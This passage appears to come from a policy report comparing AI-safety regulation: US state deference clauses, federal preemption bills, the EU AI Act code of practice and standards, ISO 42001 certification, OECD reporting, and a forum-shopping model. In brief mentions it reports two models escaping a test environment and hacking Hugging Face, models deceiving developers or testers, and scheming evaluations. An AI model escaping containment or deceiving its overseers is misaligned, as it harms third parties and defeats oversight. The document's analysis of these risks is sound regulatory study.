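| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

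### When deference lowers protection

Suppose a developer signs the EU code in January and stops following it in June. Under OpenAI's clause, which Lehane proposed, it would remain compliant in California for as long as it was a signatory, and any consequences would have to come from Brussels. If it had instead chosen a designated federal rule under SB 53, it would have to keep following that rule, so stopping in June would break California law and the Attorney General could sue.

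Deferring to another rule does no harm when that rule covers the same subject at least as strictly, the state can act if a developer breaks it, and the state can find out about the breach. California's clause is weakest on the last point. The federal rule need not require developers to send reports to the state, so the Attorney General might have the power to sue over a missing report without learning that it was missing. New York's lawmakers dealt with this by requiring developers to send the state a copy whenever they report to federal authorities.

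Equivalence can also be hard to judge. A federal rule might require reports within 24 hours but cover only incidents that kill or injure someone. Its deadline would be shorter than any of the three states' deadlines for ordinary reports, but the rule would exclude some cases of a model deceiving its developer that all three states cover. None of the statutes specifies how to weigh faster reporting against narrower coverage, so the state office has to decide.

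Such a mistake would matter most in Illinois. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the state's clause as broader than the other two, although it requires more of the federal rule. A developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the entire act, including its whistleblower protections, even though the conditions for designation don't mention them. The agency could refuse to designate a federal rule that lacks such protections on the ground that the rule doesn't address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, but the act doesn't clearly require the agency to refuse.

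All three states would reject the schemes Lehane had in mind. Neither the EU code nor certification by the developers' own Standards Authority would qualify, because neither is federal. A testing agreement is a contract between an agency and a company, not a law, regulation or guidance document. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 might count as guidance, but it is only known to cover early access to models, and a state office can't easily compare its own rules with a document the White House keeps secret.

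The federal half of OpenAI's proposal also looks worse now that the White House has stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations. If California had accepted the proposal, a developer with a testing agreement could have been exempt from the state's publication duties just as CAISI stopped publishing evaluations of that developer's models. Californians would have lost less under the European half, because signatories still answer to the European Commission under the AI Act.

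### The cost of complying twice

Developers have a reasonable complaint about overlapping incident reports. During a serious incident, the engineers who understand what happened are also trying to stop it. Each additional report, with its own deadline and definitions, takes some of their time, and three accounts written in a hurry may contradict one another. A single federal report that every state accepted would save effort when engineers are busiest, and it would probably be more accurate. In this respect, the states were right to choose incident reporting as the subject on which to defer to federal rules.

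The argument is weaker for the published documents. One framework can serve all three states with small changes, because lawmakers copied the list of subjects almost word for word. Each state also lets developers include the required information about a new model in a larger document, such as the system cards they already publish. OpenAI's governance framework uses California's definition of the risks, and the company also signed the EU code, CIO Dive reported. That takes extra work, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue can manage it. DLA Piper (2026) calls the three laws an emerging de facto national standard, because any disclosure made for one state is available everywhere.

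Harmonising paperwork would not reduce the larger costs, which come from safety work itself. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tighter security around its own training and evaluations. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but it now asked California to go further by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

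Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from newer competitors who can't afford them, though he thought the protections might still be necessary. The revenue threshold shields most start-ups for now, so the competitive effect depends on whether California extends the new duties to smaller companies. In both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI asked for rules close to what it was already doing. In 2025 it had a federal agreement and was about to sign the code, and by August 2026 it was already paying for stronger controls. That makes its requests a poor guide to how strict the law should be, though they may have been sincere.

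### Federal rules in place of state ones

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress decides whether the federal rule is good enough, and the state is bound by that decision, whereas under a deference clause the state decides and can withdraw its approval.

Attempts to preempt state AI laws have mostly failed so far. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republican lawmakers were again trying to get preemption into law.

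In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. An agency can override one only with powers Congress has given it, so much depends on how much authority existing statutes grant.

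Congress returned to the subject in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Unlike a bare moratorium, the 269-page draft would also have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo a form of outside audit, and it would have protected whistleblowers. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

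On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the states. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors want one set of national rules so that developers don't face different ones in each state. Developers would have to disclose information about their models, undergo outside audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks, with duties that vary by company size.

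A national standard can be a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that stops them from going further. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as a floor, the Illinois agency could plausibly use it under the state's deference clause, because the bill includes audits. If it passed as a ceiling, its value would depend on how strict it was and how easily regulators could update it. Americans for Responsible Innovation made this argument against simply copying SB 53 into federal law. The group wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce safety standards, which a law built on disclosure doesn't provide.

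OpenAI has become more supportive of state laws since 2025 and endorsed SB 315, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. Anthropic would accept preemption of state laws only in exchange for a strong federal law, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wants a national standards body. Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed the Joint Commitment, which defers legislation.

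These efforts have had little effect in Congress. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. That month Trump still opposed federal legislation. If his resistance to both state laws and a federal replacement succeeded, developers would have only voluntary commitments.

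*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the Democratic gains in November's midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. New York's act and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Until Congress or a federal agency produces a rule on incident reporting that the states accept, developers will have to report to each state separately.

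## The European code of practice and the European standards committees

Frontier developers that report separately to each American state must also comply with the EU's AI Act, which has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act sets out what developers must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to other texts. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, those texts are harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU relies on a code of practice until standards exist.

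*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the Commission designates it. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The EU's rules for models and its rules for tools built on them can both apply to one product. If a recruitment tool runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is responsible for the model and the company that built the tool is responsible for the tool.

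### High-risk systems and request M/613

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission first asked the two bodies for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed. In 2025 it replaced that request with M/613, which covers only the high-risk rules. The committee's seven main standards cover quality management, risk management, cybersecurity, data quality, bias, accuracy and robustness, and the duties on logging, transparency and human oversight.

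National standards bodies nominate the experts who write the drafts, and then vote on the result. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers without a vote. They explain the law and try to catch problems early. The Commission now reviews finished standards with its own staff instead of outside consultants. After the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

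The committees' first deadline was April 2025, according to slides from the Council of the EU. They missed it and a later one in August 2025. M/613 gave them until August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to take effect, so companies would have had to obey the rules before they had time to study the standards that explained how. Adam Leon Smith, one of Nannini's co-authors, attributes the delay to complex subject matter, limited resources, a large and diverse committee, and requirements in the Act that no existing international work covered. The delay gave providers of high-risk systems more time, but that doesn't show that any of them caused it.

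In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let drafts skip the formal vote. As a result, they will address comments from the public enquiry only in the next version of each standard. If a national body votes yes but asks for a correction, they will publish the uncorrected text, and the Commission may cite it. CEN and CENELEC also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

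Lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the member states' governments followed on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the rules would have applied. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

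The Commission's original proposal would have made the rules' start date depend on whether the standards were ready, with a latest date of December 2027, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The final dates are fixed, so if the committees are late again, the rules will take effect without the standards unless lawmakers intervene again.

The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was finished first and has been harmonised since October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements for organisations that provide AI systems, so the first presumption of conformity under the Act covers a company's procedures. The company still needs another way to show that its system is accurate, robust and secure.

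Many of the authorities that will enforce the high-risk rules are also late. Only eight member states had named their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Who sits on the committees

Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts, more than any other CEN-CENELEC technical committee. The experts include academics, civil society groups and many people from large technology companies. The Commission can't say how many come from industry. When Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked it for the experts' affiliations, officials replied that they held no documents with that information. The group complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting.

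American and Chinese companies have no national delegation at CEN or CENELEC, which admit only European standards bodies. They can take part in three other ways:

- A European national body can nominate someone who works for a foreign company's local office.
- Companies can join ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, directly.
- Their own national bodies vote in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. About 20 of its standards and projects overlap with JTC 21's programme and are marked as contributing to harmonised standards.

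SC 42 matters because CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards under their agreements with ISO and IEC. Some experts sit on both SC 42 and JTC 21. A company that loses an argument in JTC 21 may be able to raise it again in SC 42, where the American and Chinese standards bodies have votes, and hope that CEN and CENELEC adopt the resulting text.

EU lawmakers have limited what companies can do at ETSI. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes there than the organisations representing all the other stakeholders. Under a law passed that December, companies can still help draft standards that the Commission has requested and argue over them, but only national standards bodies can take decisions on them.

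The Commission sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC rather than ETSI, and its complaint about corporate votes may have been the reason. Choosing a standards body for its voting rules would be forum shopping by a regulator, but this motive is unproven, since the complaint doesn't mention the AI request. It is also less likely because the new law had already removed the companies' votes on requested standards, and JTC 21 had existed for almost two years by then.

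Critics see the committees as captured, meaning that the companies a rule is supposed to restrain end up controlling how it is written. Schiff (2026) warns in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* that lawmakers are handing responsibility to relatively opaque and sometimes captured technical bodies. Defenders reply that the expertise is in industry. Someone who has never trained or attacked a large model will struggle to write a good test for one, and most people with that experience work for companies. A Commission policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that people win arguments in standard-setting through knowledge rather than political pressure.

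That defence is partly right, but it also helps explain why influence is uneven. An EU advisory forum on standardisation concluded that influence depends on both the quality and the number of delegates an organisation sends. A large technology company can afford to send more and better delegates than a consumer group can.

Europe does more than ISO to correct this. EU law gives certain organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment a right to join the European committees, and the EU funds these organisations. Some ISO and IEC committees, by contrast, have refused to admit the European trade union confederation and the association for small businesses. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

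Two members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that Commission officials had weighed in on drafts that did not fit the AI Act. Formally, the Commission may not interfere with a standard's technical content once the standards bodies have accepted its request. Hennessy and Mügge treat these accounts with caution because they rest on a few confidential interviews. If the accounts are accurate, companies' control of the drafts has limits.

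A standard that required less than the Act and still received a citation would be good evidence of capture. EN 18286 is a poor test for capture because it concerns management procedures. The standards on bias, human oversight and cybersecurity will give critics more to examine.

### An ISO standard and the presumption of conformity

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A regulator applying the Act doesn't have to accept it, though a bank may accept it from a supplier. In M/613, the European Commission restates the Act's rule that the presumption applies only to standards whose references appear in the Official Journal. Before an ISO text can give the presumption, CEN and CENELEC must adopt it, with or without changes, and the Commission must then cite it in the Journal.

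Three bodies have worked on similar cybersecurity texts, all of which deal with attacks such as poisoning a model's training data or feeding it inputs designed to mislead it.

| Text | Who writes it | What it is | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | The ISO and IEC committee on information security | International guidance on security threats to AI systems | None by itself |
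| prEN 18282 | JTC 21, under M/613 | Draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Presumption of conformity if the Commission cites the final version |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | ETSI | European standard with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | None by itself |

The Commission requested only the JTC 21 standard, but ETSI's text looks more authoritative because it is labelled "EN", for a European standard, while JTC 21's is labelled "prEN", for a draft. Hennessy and Mügge counted 56 AI-related standards that ETSI had published or was writing in November 2025, and knew of none that was due to become a harmonised standard under the Commission's AI request.

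Suppose in January 2028 a regulator asks the maker of a recruitment tool to prove the tool is secure. If the maker has followed a cited version of prEN 18282, the regulator has to presume that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers, unless the regulator can show otherwise. If the maker has followed the ISO guidance or ETSI's standard instead, it may have taken the same precautions, but it has to explain how they satisfy each requirement of the Act.

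prEN 18282 had not reached public enquiry in early 2026, which is a practical problem for a company that wants to begin now. It may also become outdated quickly. Nannini and colleagues say that it treats open-ended code execution by AI agents as a risk, but that recent research classifying attacks on agents came too late for the drafts.

The code of practice has separate cybersecurity measures for protecting frontier developers' own models, so the standard will not determine what developers must do to protect them.

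### What the code does

Independent experts wrote the code with input from companies and other interested groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance. The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, which includes provisions on loss of control, is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

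Following the code gives less protection than following a harmonised standard. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance would bring, but under the Act only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The code was supposed to fill the gap until such standards existed for general-purpose models, but the committees have no request to write them because M/613 does not cover those models.

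Another advantage of signing is a seat on the taskforce meant to ensure that everyone applies the code in the same way. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chairs the taskforce. Companies that don't sign have less say in what the code's vaguer passages mean in practice.

### Who signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list names 21 that accepted the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. OpenAI asked California to accept its signature as compliance with state law.

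Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, so it was not simply avoiding safety rules. It rejected the transparency and copyright chapters, which also apply to smaller developers, and has to show by other means that it meets the duties they cover.

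A company that doesn't sign the code is still bound by the Act and must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It has to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company must make its own case that it has done enough to meet each duty.

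In practice the code may set the standard for these companies as well. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the regulator and has seen its approach at first hand, discusses the AI Office's requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler infers from them that the office expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If this reading is correct, Meta is still expected to follow the code's contents even though it has not committed to them. Meta may also face closer supervision, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

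### The AI Office's powers

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and order a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission can also interview a company's staff and cut off its access to the European market.

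The Office was adding 38 people when enforcement began. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, and employees of AI companies can report violations to it confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That may still not be enough. Lawfare cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

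The Office used its powers for the first time on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission wanted to know:

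- how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said that some companies had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

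The Commission took a harder tone in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Its known enforcement so far consists of questions and warnings, and it has not announced a fine or a recall under these powers.

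### American pressure and the developers' choices

When the first companies signed the code in August 2025, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign, Bertuzzi reported. Two months earlier, Howard Lutnick had told the American testing centre to defend US technology against burdensome foreign rules. Large EU antitrust fines on American companies have since irritated President Trump, according to McNeil, so a first large fine under the AI Act would probably become a trade dispute too.

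On the four-part test, Washington had other venues, including its own testing centre and the institute network, and could expect milder rules from them. It stated its opposition publicly, so its intent is clear. The effect of that opposition on the EU is much harder to find. Most frontier developers are American, so a concession to Washington would most naturally have weakened the rules on general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments instead postponed the high-risk rules, which also burden European companies, and the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. The United States also has not written a rule that developers must break to obey the AI Act, so its conduct is closer to lobbying than to strategic inconsistency.

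Meta's refusal to sign the code fits forum shopping better. Under the Act, Meta could prove compliance another way, it expected that route to leave it more freedom, and Kaplan gave the reasons in public. The refusal is not known to have changed the code, so it fails the fourth part of the test. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the Joint Commitment, under which each company sets its own thresholds. This is consistent with Meta preferring rules it helps to write, but the commitment has no legal force in Europe. xAI made a similar choice on a smaller scale by signing only one chapter of the code.

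American pressure may yet make the AI Office reluctant to impose its first fine. This would be difficult to observe, because outsiders could not easily tell whether the Office was holding back out of fear of Washington or for lack of staff.

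## ISO certificates and OECD reports

A company that signs the European code still answers to the AI Office, but a developer can also show good conduct without involving a regulator. It can pay an auditor to certify how it manages AI under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or answer a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7. Both are voluntary, and several of the largest American developers have done both.

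### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, it requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The company must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society.

An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company justifies including or excluding each one in a written statement. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page notes that the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls, so two certified companies may manage the same risk quite differently.

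Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit companies, normally in two stages. The auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready for the second stage, in which they interview staff and sample records to find out whether people follow the documents. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, which usually lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

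Suppose a developer's procedure requires its safety team to test every new model for deception, and a named executive to decide how to respond to the results. The auditor would ask for the procedure, some test records and the executive's decisions. If the records showed that a model had deceived its testers in a third of the runs, and the executive had accepted the risk in the way the procedure allows, the company could keep its certificate. The auditor might object more if the team had not recorded its tests, even if the model had behaved perfectly in them.

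Like other management-system standards, ISO/IEC 42001 covers procedures, so it contains no deception test and sets no minimum score for models. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model can respond to new prompts in ways that nobody saw at the time of certification. A frontier developer will also release many models during the life of one certificate, and the standard doesn't require the developer to submit any of them to the auditor before release.

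The certificate still has some value because an outsider has checked whether the company has a responsible executive and a record of its tests. A company that lacks either is unlikely to handle a dangerous result well.

### Who holds one, and for what

CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO certificates, but does not list Meta or xAI. AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certification for parts of their AI operations, and each certificate's scope defines which parts.

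Google's ISO 42001 certificate covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. The list does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the models behind these products. OpenAI's certificate appears to have a wider scope. *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, a blog post by the compliance firm Bright Defense, reports that OpenAI's security page claims coverage for its consumer and business AI products and models. Anthropic provides its certificate through an online Trust Center.

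A company also chooses and pays its certifier, so it can forum-shop on a small scale. ISO and IEC tried to limit this in 2025 with a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006. It sets requirements for certifiers and is meant to make them competent, consistent and reliable, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. National accreditation bodies check certifiers, much as the developers' planned Standards Authority would certify auditors. The certifier BSI (the British Standards Institution, not the German cybersecurity agency) has accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies.

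Accreditation is not compulsory, however. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* tells customers that the firm is not yet accredited for this standard and that its certificates under the scheme are unaccredited. But a buyer who sees only "ISO 42001 certified" on a supplier's website would have to ask who issued the certificate.

### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in that city. In December 2023 its ministers adopted a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, with 11 recommended actions. The OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025 so that organisations could describe how they follow the code. The first version had 39 questions on seven subjects:

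- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- publishing information about AI systems;
- governance and incidents;
- labelling AI-generated content;
- safety research;
- benefits to society.

By the end of November 2026 the OECD register contained 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed again in 2026, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined them. Almost any organisation that works with AI can take part. For example, a preparatory school in South Korea has filed twice.

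The register has no report from Meta, xAI or the French developer Mistral AI. Yet Meta and Mistral helped to shape the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). When the OECD (2026) launched a second version in May, Mistral was among more than 50 organisations that pledged to use it, but it had not filed a report six months later.

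Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, each reporting organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff confirm that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for supplying inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report, but someone else would have to discover the problem first.

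### What the reports contain

Two reports from April 2025 show how differently developers can answer the same questions. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers most of them by referring the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) sets out the company's risk categories and reports that more than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o and that the research group Apollo tested the o1 model for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims).

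Both reports met the requirements. Anthropic's hub may well have contained as much detail as OpenAI's answers, but a company can later change its own website, and the OECD's copy of the report preserves only the reference to it.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A reader comparing two developers' safety tests might therefore find a general policy in one report and a single model's results in the other.

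Most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Organisations described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how. They also found that companies under intense public scrutiny could give less detail, despite having the staff to give more, because they preferred to refer readers to documents they controlled.

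The second version replaced many open questions with structured ones and added questions on AI agents and systemic risks. Saeri and colleagues consider it an improvement, but point out that it has no questions about which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk.

Companies tend not to volunteer that information. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. Of the general-purpose AI developers among them, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and 15 per cent misalignment, the risk that alignment requirements address. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not listed, and both publish more on misalignment than most companies. Whether a company acknowledges a risk also doesn't show whether it is managing that risk.

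Some of those who filed reports have resisted publishing a comparison of them, which is the most obvious remedy. Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participants and then showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo, where some participants objected strongly. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* gives their reasons, which were that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage participation. This is a fair concern while nobody verifies the answers, since a company that admits a weakness would score worse than one that conceals it. Bogen and colleagues suggest that reports should state which parts have been independently audited, by whom, when and with what findings, which would reduce the penalty for honesty.

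Interviewees told Ema and colleagues that filing did help inside companies, because it made departments talk to each other and see who was responsible for what. Climate reporting offers some hope that disclosure can also change conduct, though the best evidence comes from mandatory reporting. Saeri and colleagues cite a study that found British listed companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after the government required them to report.

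### Why a company picks a lenient certifier

Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* describes how companies choose between strict and friendly certifiers. The *American Economic Review* published it in 2006 under a shorter title. In the model, a sponsor, such as a company with a new technology, needs to convince users of the technology's worth. The sponsor first chooses a certifier. Some certifiers care more about the sponsor's interests and others more about quality for users. The certifier then examines the technology and decides whether to endorse it, and users then decide whether to adopt it.

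A certifier friendly to a technology's sponsor is more likely to endorse the technology, but its endorsement is less convincing. The sponsor therefore wants the friendliest certifier that users will still believe. The sponsor can also win users over with concessions, such as free licences for its patents.

The following simplification is not Lerner and Tirole's own. It leaves out concessions and keeps only the choice of certifier:

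1. Quality is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Neither the sponsor nor the buyers know it in advance.
2. A certifier passes anything above a threshold *t*, which buyers know.
3. Buyers adopt the product if its expected quality, given a pass, is at least 0.6.

Without a certificate, expected quality is 0.5 and nobody buys. After a pass, quality lies between *t* and 1, so buyers expect the midpoint, (1 + *t*)/2. This reaches the 0.6 they require when *t* = 0.2. A stricter certifier would also persuade buyers, but the sponsor would be more likely to fail, so the sponsor chooses *t* = 0.2 and passes with probability 0.8.

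Suppose buyers trust a second sponsor less and believe that its product's quality lies between 0 and 0.8. After a pass they expect a quality of (0.8 + *t*)/2, which reaches 0.6 only when *t* = 0.4. The product then passes with probability 0.5, because it must fall in the upper half of its range. If this sponsor used the first sponsor's certifier, buyers would expect a quality of only 0.5 after a pass and would refuse to buy.

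| What buyers believe about quality | Expected quality without a certificate | Most lenient threshold that persuades them | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 1 | 0.6 | None needed | No test to pass |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Between 0 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A less trusted sponsor must choose a tougher certifier, while one with an excellent reputation does not need to. A lenient certificate can therefore indicate either that buyers already trust the company or that it has something to hide. In Lerner and Tirole's full model, sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users. If there are few certifiers, a sponsor may have to concede more than it would like.

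Benjamin Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested the theory in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007), using the characteristics and written policies of about 60 standard-setting organisations. They measured how far each organisation favoured technology sponsors over users, and what concessions it required from sponsors, mainly through its rules on disclosing patents and licensing them cheaply or for free. As the theory predicts, organisations that were friendlier to sponsors required fewer concessions. This link was weaker where sponsors had few organisations to choose from. Friendlier organisations also tended to have better standards.

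These correlations between organisations don't directly show how any company made its choice. Companies that set up a standards body for their own convenience would probably give it both a structure that favours them and easy licensing terms, which would produce much the same pattern even if no company shopped around among existing bodies.

The OECD reports fit the theory loosely. Bogen and colleagues found that some smaller developers wrote detailed, audit-style reports that referred to several standards, to appear more mature than their size suggested. The best-known developers had enough of a reputation to send readers to their own websites instead. But they also have more published material to link to, so reputation may not be the reason.

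### Where the theory fails for AI safety

In Lerner and Tirole's model, buyers protect themselves by ignoring certificates that are too easy to get. This works poorly if the product harms people other than the buyer. A bank that buys a model wants it to be accurate and to keep customers' data private. It has much less reason to pay extra for assurance that the model won't help a stranger attack a hospital or evade its developer's control, because most of the harm would fall on others.

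In the example above, suppose that buyers still require an expected quality of 0.6, but that anyone who counted the harm to outsiders would require 0.8. Meeting the higher requirement would take a threshold of 0.6, which the first sponsor would pass with probability 0.4. The sponsor will still choose the certifier with *t* = 0.2, because that is enough for its customers. Half of the products that pass will have a quality between 0.2 and 0.6, and a certifier with *t* = 0.6 would have rejected them.

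This also weakens any case against regulation drawn from the model. Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulating the choice of certifier can't improve matters for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation makes matters worse for attractive ones. Those results concern sponsors and users, so they don't establish what a government should do about people who neither sell nor use the technology.

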